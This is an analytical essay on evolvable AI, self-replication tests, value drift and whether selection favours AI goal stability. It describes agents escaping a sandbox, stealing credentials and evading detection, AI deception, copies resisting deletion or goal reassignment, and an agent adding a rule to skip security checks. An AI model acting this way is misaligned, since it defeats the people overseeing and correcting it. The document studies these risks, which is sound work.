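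AI already has much of what it needs to become evolvable, since people fine-tune, merge and redistribute models. But The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that the paper it covers identifies two thresholds AI hasn't crossed, because AI systems still rely on people for maintenance and deployment policies still prevent open-ended evolution.

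The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system for improving coding agents, blurs the boundary between natural selection and breeding. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think such techniques are moving toward an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that this is breeding because success still depends mainly on coding tests that humans chose. He is right about the selection, but a language model produces the variation. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will need measurable thresholds to judge when a deployment has become too evolvable. They would assess the whole system around a model as well as the model itself.

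### Faster than biology, and without human-level intelligence

AI could evolve much faster than animals because it can inherit what its ancestors learned. A blacksmith's children don't inherit her strong arms or her knowledge of iron. But if an AI agent works out a better way to find bugs, its developers can train that skill into its weights, and every later copy will have it. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. According to *Instrumental succession*, ordinary training is already partly Lamarckian because the phrases people use most in their writing become part of the model.

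AI systems may not have to wait for random changes to produce useful abilities. The PNAS paper suggests that a language model could predict which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria acquiring resistance genes from other lineages.

Boudry and Friederich would call such evolution less Darwinian because foresight guides it. They say the same of AI that improves itself, which they expect to plan its own development instead of relying on blind trial and error. But dog breeding is reassuring because the foresight belongs to humans who prefer friendly dogs. An AI that deliberately improved its own ability to spread would be a poor example of natural selection but could still be very dangerous. Boudry and Friederich don't deny this, and object only that natural selection wouldn't be the cause.

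The PNAS paper also argues that AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. The rabies virus is far simpler than any mammal, but it changes mammals' behaviour in ways that help it spread. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AI and humans share resources, so an efficient self-replicator would eventually divert some that we need to survive. *Robot Evolution* had similarly argued in 2021 that physical robots with animal-level intelligence could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated.

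The rabies example supports a claim about harm better than one about dominance, since rabies kills mammals but doesn't control their collective behavior. Cyanobacteria, which the paper also discusses, are a closer parallel. These microbes have no intelligence, but the oxygen they released transformed the atmosphere and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. However, they had an immense amount of time, and the organisms they harmed couldn't shut them down.

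### Can the breeder stay in control?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't find the comparison with dogs reassuring, even if AI development resembles breeding. Farmers select cows for milk and sheep for wool, traits that don help the animals escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people were able to control animals because they had more of it. Breeding AI for intelligence could therefore reduce the advantage that lets people control it.

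Boudry counters that people have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and they now far outplay grandmasters without having become any harder to control. But nothing a program learns from chess would help it stop someone from switching it off. Companies now want agents that can write software, find security holes and work unsupervised, and an agent would need the same skills to copy itself onto another computer. Boudry is right that these skills don't bring a desire to escape, but they do make it harder to recall a system that behaves badly for any other reason.

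Another dispute is over the number of breeders. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, alter and redistribute them. The PNAS paper says this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a social platform selects for engagement, and criminals select for skill at evading filters. Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced medieval crops and dogs. Those breeders all wanted different things, and he thinks such variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

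This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that most AI will become selfish, but it is less reassuring about the worst strain of AI. Someone who released a self-copying AI system could affect computers around the world, whereas a careless dog breeder can ruin only a few litters. Boudry himself thinks it plausible that an accidental or malicious release "is bound to happen at some point".

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated in their paper how close it was. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published with the letter, argues that breeding can also go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI by its "phenotype", meaning its observable behaviour, and testing behaviour can miss rare catastrophic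 failures.

An invented example shows how easily this could happen. If a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, testers who try it on ten thousand tasks have a 99% chance of missing the failure. A service that used the model for ten million tasks a day would have about ten such failures daily.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that such testing carries some risk, but notes that breeders judged animals by their outward traits for millennia. That record is less reassuring when applied to AI. Dogs vary, so breeders discover bad temperaments gradually, with limited harm each time. Copies of one AI model share the same faults, and a company may have deployed millions of copies before it discovers a fault.

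Boudry also disagrees with the PNAS paper about deception. Müller and colleagues write in it that deception gives AI leverage over humans whether it evolved or emerged from training, and that this could help a system gain the ability to replicate. Boudry answers that an animal's deception serves its reproduction, whereas a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he argued that deceptive behaviour lowers a model's fitness because labs retrain models that display it. If labs act on the deception they catch, a model benefits from having faults they miss, even if it doesn't intend to hide them.

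*The Selfish Machine* contains a better reply. Deception could build up by natural selection only if each generation were slightly more deceptive than the last and developers never found an effective response. Boudry and Friederich say nobody has given a compelling reason to expect this.

The response in PNAS also rests partly on the precautionary principle. It quotes the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go further than the declaration and leave out the question of cost. They write that because some experts consider the collapse of human society possible, the only acceptable course is to address the risks according to the worst outcomes in the range of expert opinion.

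Boudry objects that precaution can itself do harm. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he grants that a narrower precautionary principle might be reasonable for truly catastrophic and irreversible risks. Precaution can justify acting before anyone knows whether AI will evolve out of control, but it doesn't help estimate how likely that is. Boudry is close to the other side on one important measure, since he supports banning the release of self-replicating AI into the wild.

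### Can AI reproduce outside human control?

The disagreement about timing depends on whether AI systems can reproduce when people don't want them to. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 essay, describes a meeting at which Joshua Lederberg, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve into humanity's successors. The essay replies that this can't happen unless computers learn to replicate themselves completely without human intervention.

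That requirement is too strict. bturtel points out in *Darwin's LLMs* that parasites depend on hosts with different genes. A cold virus can't reproduce without human cells, but that doesn't put it under human control. Similarly, an AI system could run on computers we built and electricity we generate and still spread against our wishes, if we couldn't find it or couldn't afford to shut down the machines it used.

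The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills involved. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), includes simplified tests of whether AI can replicate across computers on its own. Success rates on the institute's self-replication evaluations rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

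These figures measure success on the component tasks of replication, so a 60% score doesn't mean that a model has a 60% chance of escaping. UK AISI's RepliBench runs the tasks in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and where possible simulates outside services such as cloud providers and payment processors. AISI says that a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but that one that can do them all may still fail at the whole job. If replication took five independent steps, for example, a model that managed each one 60% of the time would complete the sequence in only 8% of attempts. At 90% per step, it would succeed in 59%, so steady progress on the components could produce a sudden jump in the overall result.

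AISI concluded that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". They struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. AISI also had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

Müller and colleagues cite later evidence that sounds more alarming. They say a 2025 preprint shows AI systems replicating without being explicitly told to, and a 2026 preprint shows them making unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that host them. But their own April paper had said, according to a summary in The Brighter Side of News, that no known agent was capable of full self-replication. The 2025 preprint was already available, so the difference probably depends on what counts as "full". An AI system can copy files to another machine much more easily than it can find computers, pay for them and stay on them for months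 while people try to remove it.

A reader commenting on Boudry's second essay thinks that events have already made the debate out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By the reader's account, the agents stole credentials and used a swarm of short-lived sandboxes to evade detection, which amounted to self-preservation and replication in practice. The attack makes it hard to maintain Boudry's claim that AI has been under total domestication for its entire existence. But for selection to begin, escaped agents would also have to leave lasting copies that differed in ways that affected their survival.

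Boudry argues that if some AI did go feral, its history as a domesticated system would probably handicap it at first. He is responding to the paper's warning of a possible "Wuhan moment". The coronavirus came from a lineage that had been evolving in the wild for a very long time, whereas people have bred AI for usefulness. Müller and colleagues say that he misread the comparison, which was about a failure to regulate known risks. Evidence from biology partly supports each side. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, says that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that many have returned to it anyway.

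Trying to eradicate feral AI could also make it more resistant. Suppose there are a million ordinary copies and ten resistant ones. In each round, defenders remove 90% of the ordinary copies and 50% of the resistant ones, and every survivor is replaced by three copies of itself. After eight rounds only about 320 copies remain, which looks like success, but about 80% of them are resistant, and the population grows from then on. The PNAS paper argues more generally, with antibiotic resistance as its model, that any imperfect control will select for the ability to get around it.

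Boudry agrees that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe. Computer viruses, some of which can alter their own code, have been evolving alongside antivirus software for decades, and neither side has won for good. He thinks this would change only if a rogue system improved itself so quickly that nobody had time to respond. He says we would need docile AI to keep up with feral AI and hunt it down. That might well work, but it would mean trusting AI with much of our defence, including decisions that people would be too slow to make.

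## Does selection favour agents that keep their goals, and at what cost?

Docile AI could keep hunting down feral AI only if it stayed docile through every copy, update and redesign. Goal stability here covers an agent's copies and successors as well as the agent itself. Its opposite is value drift, a change in final goals that the original agent would not have endorsed. Many writers expect advanced AI to resist value drift, for two different reasons. One is that a capable agent would see why it should protect its goals. The other is that lineages that keep whatever made them succeed will outgrow lineages that lose it, even if no agent in them thinks about its goals.

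### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any self-improving system will protect its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) restates the argument with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Even without disliking checkers or having any sense of self, the robot would resist if someone tried to add checkers to its goals, because it would end up playing less chess.

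Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers the motive to preserve goals even more basic than survival for software agents. A program that can copy itself loses little when one computer breaks down, as long as a copy with the same goals carries on. If the computer keeps running but the goals change, nothing is left to pursue the original goals. The argument covers only final goals, because an agent will drop a subgoal whenever it finds a better way to achieve its final goals.

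The reasoning depends on which goals the agent uses to judge the change. Suppose it scores outcomes with a utility function u and could replace it with another, u′. It should compare two expected values:

E[u | keep u] and E[u | adopt u′]

The agent scores both options with u, because u is what it cares about when it decides. A future self that aims at u will usually achieve more of u than one that aims at something else, so the agent keeps u. But an agent that scored the second option with u′ could choose a u′ that gives every outcome the maximum score, and then do nothing. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They concluded that the ability to modify oneself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modification and judges the future by its current utility function.

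Many AI systems don't work this way. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that model-free learners, which choose actions without using a model of the world to evaluate future scenarios, don't meet the conditions. Neither does Q-learning, a common method. It scores each action as if the best actions will follow, so it misses how a modification might change later choices. The argument can also fail if a change to the goal counts as good by the goal's own standard, which may happen when a system learns its goals from data.

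Even an agent that meets all the conditions may have good reasons to change its goals. In Bostrom's example, an agent that misses out on deals because nobody trusts it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify the change. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would give up some of its goals rather than be destroyed. The paper calls such situations rare and artificial. They may be rare for a single agent with no rivals, but competition regularly produces bargaining, poverty and defeat.

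### Why stable lineages might spread

The population argument depends only on the fact that a useful trait can't spread unless new copies inherit it reliably, so it applies even to agents that don't plan ahead. A line of scheduling assistants that never double-book anyone will outgrow an otherwise equal line whose copies sometimes lose that trait.

In *Embracing competitive developments*, which argues for moving minds onto computers, Koene (2011) applies this reasoning to minds in general. He argues that where competition is everywhere, a thinking entity above all needs a reward mechanism that is self-consistent and oriented towards survival. Much of the advantage comes from the orientation towards survival. An agent could be consistent in wanting to count grains of sand, but its consistency wouldn't help it win customers or computers.

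The two arguments can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a medical assistant might have the goal of getting people well, which sometimes means telling them to log off and see a doctor. A copy that drifts towards keeping them talking gets more use, so its descendants spread. The original assistant would have considered this value drift and tried to prevent it, for the reason Omohundro gives. But selection preserves whatever helps a lineage reproduce, which may not include the founder's goals.

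### Where drift comes from

Drift can come from learning, from the redesign of successors, and from divergence among copies that do different work.

Learning can change an AI agent's behaviour even when its weights stay fixed, because the agent also acts on the record of what it has done so far. Arike and colleagues tested this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). All the agents they tested drifted further from their goals when a task required adaptive behaviour over a long period and involved competing goals. The agents also appeared to repeat patterns more as the record got longer.

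*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent ran a simulated hedge fund with instructions to maximize profit, while news and messages pushed it towards cutting emissions instead. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted over 30 steps, while the newer models barely drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and continue it for ten more steps. Several continued to drift from the goal, and some seemed to recognise the right goal but failed to pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

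These agents drifted from an instruction, which is not the same as acquiring a new final goal. Some of the drift may have been confusion, since GPT-5-mini kept to its goal only after the researchers spelled out that it had to reinvest the stocks it already held. But the experiment shows that an agent's history can act as part of its design. If one agent hands its notes to the next, it can pass on its drift too, even though the second agent's weights don't change.

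Redesign can change much more at once. When developers or an AI system build a successor with a new architecture or a new round of training, they may change its goals unintentionally. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that modify themselves, cites evidence that even harmless-looking further training can make a model less safe.

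Identical copies can also diverge. After a year, a copy that has negotiated with suppliers will have different memories and habits from one that has comforted bereaved customers. If copies drift independently and at random, two of them will typically end up about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the original. They might then stop trusting one another, which would weaken the loyalty that Hamilton's rule predicts among copies.

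### What it costs to keep goals fixed

Exact copying with error checks is the way to protect an agent's goals that takes the fewest resources. A short digital fingerprint of a file will reveal almost any accidental change, and spare copies can repair the damage. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote fails there only about three times in a trillion. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it possible to store complex values digitally, and that error correction and copies in many places could then preserve them for a very long time. They think institutions run on such values could easily become so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action would disrupt them.

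That claim is about what is feasible, not what would win a competition. The exception for intelligent action matters a great deal here because a rival lineage can act intelligently. A stored file is also only a record, and the agents that act on it must still interpret it and want to follow it.

Resetting an agent to a stored version undoes drift from learning and divergence. In Shulman (2010), *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, the agents are emulations, software models of human brains accurate enough to do a person's work. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and focused, copy it for a short job, then delete the copy and use a fresh one for the next job. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs of less than an hour.

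The same routine would keep goals fixed, because the employer could test the saved version thoroughly, including in staged situations, and delete each copy before experience could change it much. Goal stability would then be a by-product of a practice that was already profitable. But the copies would have to accept deletion, and those concerned about their own survival would prefer to escape. Shulman therefore expects competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. With wages down to the cost of running a copy, even a modest productivity advantage could let such a group outbid everyone else for computers.

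Shulman made the same case for intelligent programs in general in a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The argument applies only partly to software that isn't modelled on a brain. Such software doesn't get tired or bored, so a reset would bring smaller gains, though it could still clear away a long record that was leading an agent astray. Resets also erase what the agent has learned. An agent that spends one hour in every twenty rereading its notes to recover it loses 5% of its working time, and if the notes contain the source of the drift, the agent may start to drift again.

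Mutual checking lets copies keep their experience, but it takes more computing power. A full-time checker for every worker would double the computing power needed, so most lineages would check only a sample of decisions. Copies of one design also tend to miss the same faults. Shulman describes a stronger arrangement for enforcing treaties between superorganisms, in which each inspection team includes members from every lineage and any member can alert the outside world. Such a team would be harder to corrupt, but the lineages would first have to agree on how to run it.

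A lineage could also save effort by having simple goals. It is easy to check whether a copy still tries to deliver as many parcels as possible, and much harder to check whether it still treats people fairly. Bostrom notes that an agent has reason to delete part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of storage or computation and is unlikely ever to matter. Storing a complicated goal takes few resources, so the computation needed to process it at every decision is probably the bigger concern. Deleting part of the goals helps protect the rest, but the deleted part could be the concern for people.

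Formal proof would be the most demanding way for an agent to protect its goals. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, so that the same goals repeat like tiles on a floor. A parent agent might insist on proof that whatever its child does will be safe. If the child also acts only on proof, the parent would like to reason that anything the child proves safe really is safe.

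Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules out this shortcut. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. So a consistent parent can't prove that its own proof system is always right, and can't trust everything proved by a child that uses the same system. It could trust a child with a weaker system, but the grandchild would need a weaker one still. *Tiling Agents*, a short explanation of the idea, calls this limit on trust the Löbian obstacle.

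The obstacle arises in the most straightforward version of the theory, so it doesn't rule out every kind of proof. But nobody can state precisely what goals most present-day AI systems have, let alone prove that a successor will have the same ones. A lineage that waited for such proofs would fall behind one that ran a few quick tests. Competition favours whatever protection uses the fewest resources and still works well enough to keep a lineage reproducing, even if a more demanding method would keep its goals much safer.

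### When does stability pay for itself?

The figures below are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose two lineages start out with equal numbers and would grow equally fast if neither drifted nor paid for protection. The protected lineage spends enough on checks and resets to reduce its growth by 2% a generation, and never drifts. The unprotected lineage spends nothing, but 5% of its copies in each generation drift into something that leaves no descendants. After 100 generations, the ratio between them is:

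(0.98 / 0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22

So the protected lineage outnumbers the other by about 22 to 1, and stability has paid for itself many times over. Now add a lineage that starts with the same numbers but has different goals, which happen to serve reproduction just as well. It pays nothing for protection and loses nothing to drift, because copies whose goals change still reproduce at the same rate. Its ratio to the protected lineage after 100 generations is:

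(1 / 0.98)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.5

This lineage outcompetes the protected lineage only because it spends no resources protecting goals that make no difference to reproduction. It might even have begun as a copy that drifted away from the protected lineage. Selection therefore favours stable goals only where drift harms reproduction.

Selection doesn't favour perfect goal preservation either. Suppose a less thorough method reduces growth by only 0.5% and prevents nine tenths of the harmful drift. A lineage using it would outnumber the fully protected one by about 2.8 to 1 after 100 generations, and the copies that still drift would die out. But if those copies could reproduce as well as the others, the lineage would still thrive, while the same rate of drift would leave only 61% of it with the founder's goals after 100 generations and less than 1% after 1,000.

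If full protection of goals reduced growth by only 0.01% a generation, the lineage with other goals would be 1% ahead after 100 generations, and luck or a small difference in skill could easily outweigh that lead. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give good reasons to think that storing values will take very few resources, but it is far less certain how many it will take to make sure that a changing population still acts on them.

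The illustration also assumes that lineages can't interfere with one another. A sufficiently powerful protected lineage could shut down its rivals or deny them computers. A singleton could bear the 2% burden indefinitely, since it would have no rivals left to outcompete it. Goal stability is therefore easier to maintain once competition has ended.

### The price of not changing

A lineage can also suffer from being too stable, because what helps it spread may change. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'*, an essay that predicts evolution will defeat human control of AI, uses the example of sickle cell disease. One copy of the gene variant protects against malaria but two copies cause the disease, so the variant is a burden where malaria is uncommon. An AI design that suits today's customers and security systems could likewise become a liability if those change.

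In principle, an agent could keep its final goals fixed and change everything else. An agent whose goal is to make money for its owner could switch from selling umbrellas to selling sunscreen without any value drift. This would be straightforward if its goals were stored separately from everything that learning changes, but nobody knows how to find such a store in present-day AI models. Training changes one large set of weights, which affect both what a model can do and which goals it tends to pursue. Freezing the weights to protect the goals also freezes the knowledge in them.

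Owners also want to be able to change an agent's goals. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their original instructions to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers warn that agents that resist drift may also be less open to correction. When people choose which agents to copy, many will prefer agents they can easily reassign.

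Competition can make the trade-off harsher. Shulman imagines changes to emulations that raise productivity but carry some risk of insanity or altered values. A lineage that refuses them might no longer earn enough to pay for its computers, so competition could force nearly everyone to accept the risk. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the extreme precaution of preventing any reasoning that could plausibly lead to drift. They recognise that this would halt progress in philosophy. It might also slow technology, since people often have to settle philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely. An isolated institution could perhaps tolerate this, but a company with competitors probably couldn't.

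### Why exact copying doesn't solve redesign

A digital fingerprint can show that a file has changed, but a successor is supposed to differ from its parent, so detecting a change doesn't show whether its goals have changed. *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’* starts with a simpler case, in which a cosmic ray flips a bit in stored data and comparison with a reference copy is enough to repair it. Comparison doesn't reveal whether a program will produce a harmful output in a new situation, because the program may contain exactly the code it is supposed to. If the program also learns, there is no longer a fixed version for it to match. Somebody has to judge whether a design that works differently from its parent will still pursue the same goals in situations that neither has faced.

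Exact copying can even make matters worse by preserving a fault. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own method of improvement. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which an ordinary check would reject. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

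Small risks add up over repeated redesigns. If each redesign had an independent 99% chance of preserving the original goals, they would have only a 37% chance of surviving 100 redesigns. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes measuring drift after each cycle of self-improvement against thresholds learned from earlier data, and weighing gains in ability against losses in alignment. This could catch changes that show up in the measurements. But a redesign can also alter the improvement process, and Pu and colleagues warn that this may invalidate earlier safety checks. The lineage would then have to spend resources on new checks as well as new designs.

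How much this matters depends on whether the effort of preserving goals must be repeated for each generation. A very capable AI might work out once how to give a successor its own goals, then reuse the method with little effort for every later generation. It would have strong reasons to do that initial work, since its own goals are at stake. Alternatively, each new kind of mind might need a new method, and the problem might grow as fast as the ability to solve it. Nobody has yet built the systems that would settle this, and the answer could differ between small improvements to a familiar design and a switch to a new one.

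*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* takes the pessimistic side, arguing that only another self-sustaining, learning AI could supervise such an AI, and that the supervisor would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. It also argues that among quadrillions of variants in code and hardware, some are bound to have an advantage in spreading, even inside a single unified AI. The second argument is a good reason to expect some selection, but it doesn't show that selection would overpower correction. A supervisor would only need to catch enough variants to stop the harmful ones from growing in number.

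Salib thinks some agents might hold back from improving themselves, which would protect their goals. But if a less cautious rival went ahead and its successor worked better, the cautious agent would keep its goals but lose customers, computers and influence to the rival's lineage.

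## Which goals survive competition?

An agent can protect its goals perfectly and still lose, because pursuing them takes resources. The usual example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Every paperclip takes steel, energy and machine time that a rival could spend on growing. If that disadvantage adds up, competition would eventually leave only the goals of survival and growth, and any goal of looking after people would disappear. Some writers think this refutes the orthogonality thesis. Others reply that a patient agent can grow now and make its paperclips later.

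### The overhead argument

Berglas, in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, argues that every agent's only real goal is to exist. An apple tree grows juicy fruit because people look after trees that do, which helps its genes persist. Similarly, an AI makes paperclips because its makers would otherwise turn it off. Once people have lost control of it, making paperclips no longer helps it survive.

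Berglas then imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers. An error makes one of them lose its goal and keep only a tendency to preserve itself. Because it no longer wastes anything on paperclips, it becomes better at surviving than the others and displaces them over time. He compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person might manage it for a while, but a puff of wind will eventually topple the pencil, and it won't stand up again by itself.

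Even a small overhead is enough, given time. Suppose two agents start with equal resources and get the same return on whatever they reinvest. One diverts 1% of everything it has to paperclips in each period, while the other reinvests everything. After n periods, the paperclip maker's size as a fraction of its rival's is:

0.99ⁿ

The paperclip maker's size relative to its rival's falls to about a half after 69 periods, a tenth after 229 and a hundredth after 458. Reaching half takes about 69 years if each period is a year, or about ten weeks if each is a day.

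The result depends heavily on what the 1% is a share of. If resources grow by 5% a period and the paperclip maker diverts only 1% of the growth, it takes about 1,455 periods to fall to half its rival's size. In both cases it keeps growing in absolute terms. Falling behind becomes dangerous when the two agents need the same scarce resources, such as computers or electricity, because the larger agent can outbid the smaller one.

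A goal is also overhead only if nobody rewards the agent for pursuing it. While people pay for paperclips, they will keep a machine that makes them and scrap one that stops. Berglas accepts this, so in his argument the AI drops the goal only after people have lost control. Similarly, an assistant that spends 1% of its computing time checking its answers may attract enough extra customers to make up for the lost time. Looking after humans would become pure overhead only if humans had nothing left to offer in return.

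Berglas is too quick to infer what agents want from what survives. The "goal" of an apple tree's genes is a way of describing which genes persisted, and the tree doesn't want anything. People are products of natural selection too, but some choose celibacy or die for strangers. When readers raised these cases, Berglas answered that they were rare. But contraception isn't rare, and it reduces the number of descendants people have. Selection may eventually change that, but it takes many generations. Until selection has had that long to act on AIs, a new AI could have almost any goal its makers gave it, deliberately or by accident.

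Competition doesn't have to reduce agents to bare survival. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that human values aren't arbitrary, because they came out of the same Malthusian competition (a struggle among populations that outgrow their resources) as the rest of complex life. People care about their children and friends because such attachments helped our ancestors. This is good evidence that rich values can survive competition. It is weak evidence that human values would survive among machines because, as Berglas points out, software needn't have children and so has no use for parental love.

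Even if selection removed every goal except survival, it wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that the thesis concerns only which agents are possible. It contrasts the thesis with "inevitabilist" claims, such as that any AI will turn out to pursue only its own survival. Selection can make a design rare or extinct without making it impossible. Berglas's argument is better understood as a prediction about which goals would be common after a long competition.

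### Could intelligence itself be the surviving goal?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted in April 2026 on the discussion forum LessWrong, avoids that mistake. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But it argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition are unlikely to produce such an agent.

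The essay adds a second kind of overhead, the work of understanding the goal. As an AI grows more intelligent, it may replace the concepts it uses to describe the world. "Paperclip" is a rough human concept for bits of bent wire, and it isn't part of fundamental physics. An AI that kept a goal about paperclips would have to keep translating that goal into its new concepts and deciding, for example, whether a loop of wire too small to hold paper still counts. The essay argues that an agent with this extra work may lose to rivals that pursue power and general ability more directly.

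The essay therefore predicts that the winners will value intelligence itself. Intelligence helps in many niches, including new ones, whereas a claw helps an animal in only one. Agents first use intelligence as a means to other goals, and selection gradually makes it a goal in itself. This idea owes a lot to the philosopher Nick Land, whom the essay acknowledges as a strong influence. Land thinks that self-preservation, acquiring resources and increasing intelligence are what agency itself becomes under selection, rather than tools for reaching some other goal. Neither view offers humans any protection, and the essay says that a real superintelligence might be utterly indifferent to whether we survive.

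Its main evidence comes from people. Our ancestors wanted status and liked to explore the next valley, and their descendants built the Large Hadron Collider and went to Antarctica. This suggests that simple drives broaden as intelligence grows. It is less clear that they broaden towards intelligence, because people have also used their intelligence to pursue pleasure, for example by inventing better desserts and building Las Vegas.

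An agent that valued intelligence for its own sake would also be at a disadvantage against a rival that used only as much intelligence as it needed. The first agent would keep devoting resources to extra thought after this had stopped helping it grow. It would also have to decide what counts as intelligence, which may be harder than deciding what counts as a paperclip.

One reader raised the example of ants, which are very successful without being clever. Small programs that replicated using few resources, mutated quickly and copied useful tricks from one another might likewise outcompete very intelligent agents. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the world, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. That is a good reply about dominance, but it implies that unintelligent things can survive alongside whoever is dominant.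 There may also be no single ranking of competitors. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) notes in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

Several LessWrong commenters objected that few people hold the view the essay attacks. They read even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis as a claim about how hard it would be to design a mind with a given goal from scratch, and thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others. They are right about what the thesis was meant to say, but the misreading seems to be common. One commenter quoted a small poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals.

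Arbital's definition also makes the essay's argument more relevant to the thesis than these commenters allowed. In its strong form, the thesis is that an agent with a given goal faces no difficulty except working out how to achieve it. Arbital adds that the thesis would be in doubt if agents had special difficulty ensuring that they kept pursuing any goal other than kindness to all sapient life. By the same reasoning, it would be in doubt if they had special difficulty with any goal other than intelligence. So the extra work of translating "paperclip" is relevant to the thesis if it is real and greater for some goals than for others. The essay doesn't estimate how much work this is, and a superintelligence might settle what counts as a paperclip quickly and need to do so only once.

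### Compete now, spend later

The overhead argument assumes that the paperclip maker makes paperclips all along, but an intelligent one probably wouldn't. Arbital replies that an AI with no interest in science for its own sake can still do science "for now" if this leads to more paperclips later. If a human critic can see that making paperclips too early is a losing strategy, a superintelligence presumably can too.

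Suppose, in the example with 5% growth, that a patient paperclip maker reinvests everything for 300 periods, while an impatient one turns 1% of all it has into paperclips each period. By the end, the patient one is about 20 times as large. If both then turn everything they own into paperclips, the patient one ends up with about 16 times as many, even counting those the impatient one made earlier.

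During those 300 periods, the patient paperclip maker behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to grow. Selection acts on what agents do and the results, so it can't favour one of these agents over the other while the paperclip maker is waiting.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, uses this reasoning against the common fear that evolution will strip away altruism. He compares someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people to someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Both would begin by surviving and gathering resources, because an altruist who began by making people happy would let the other expand unchecked. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from one of Christiano's later essays. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy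 works for anyone else.

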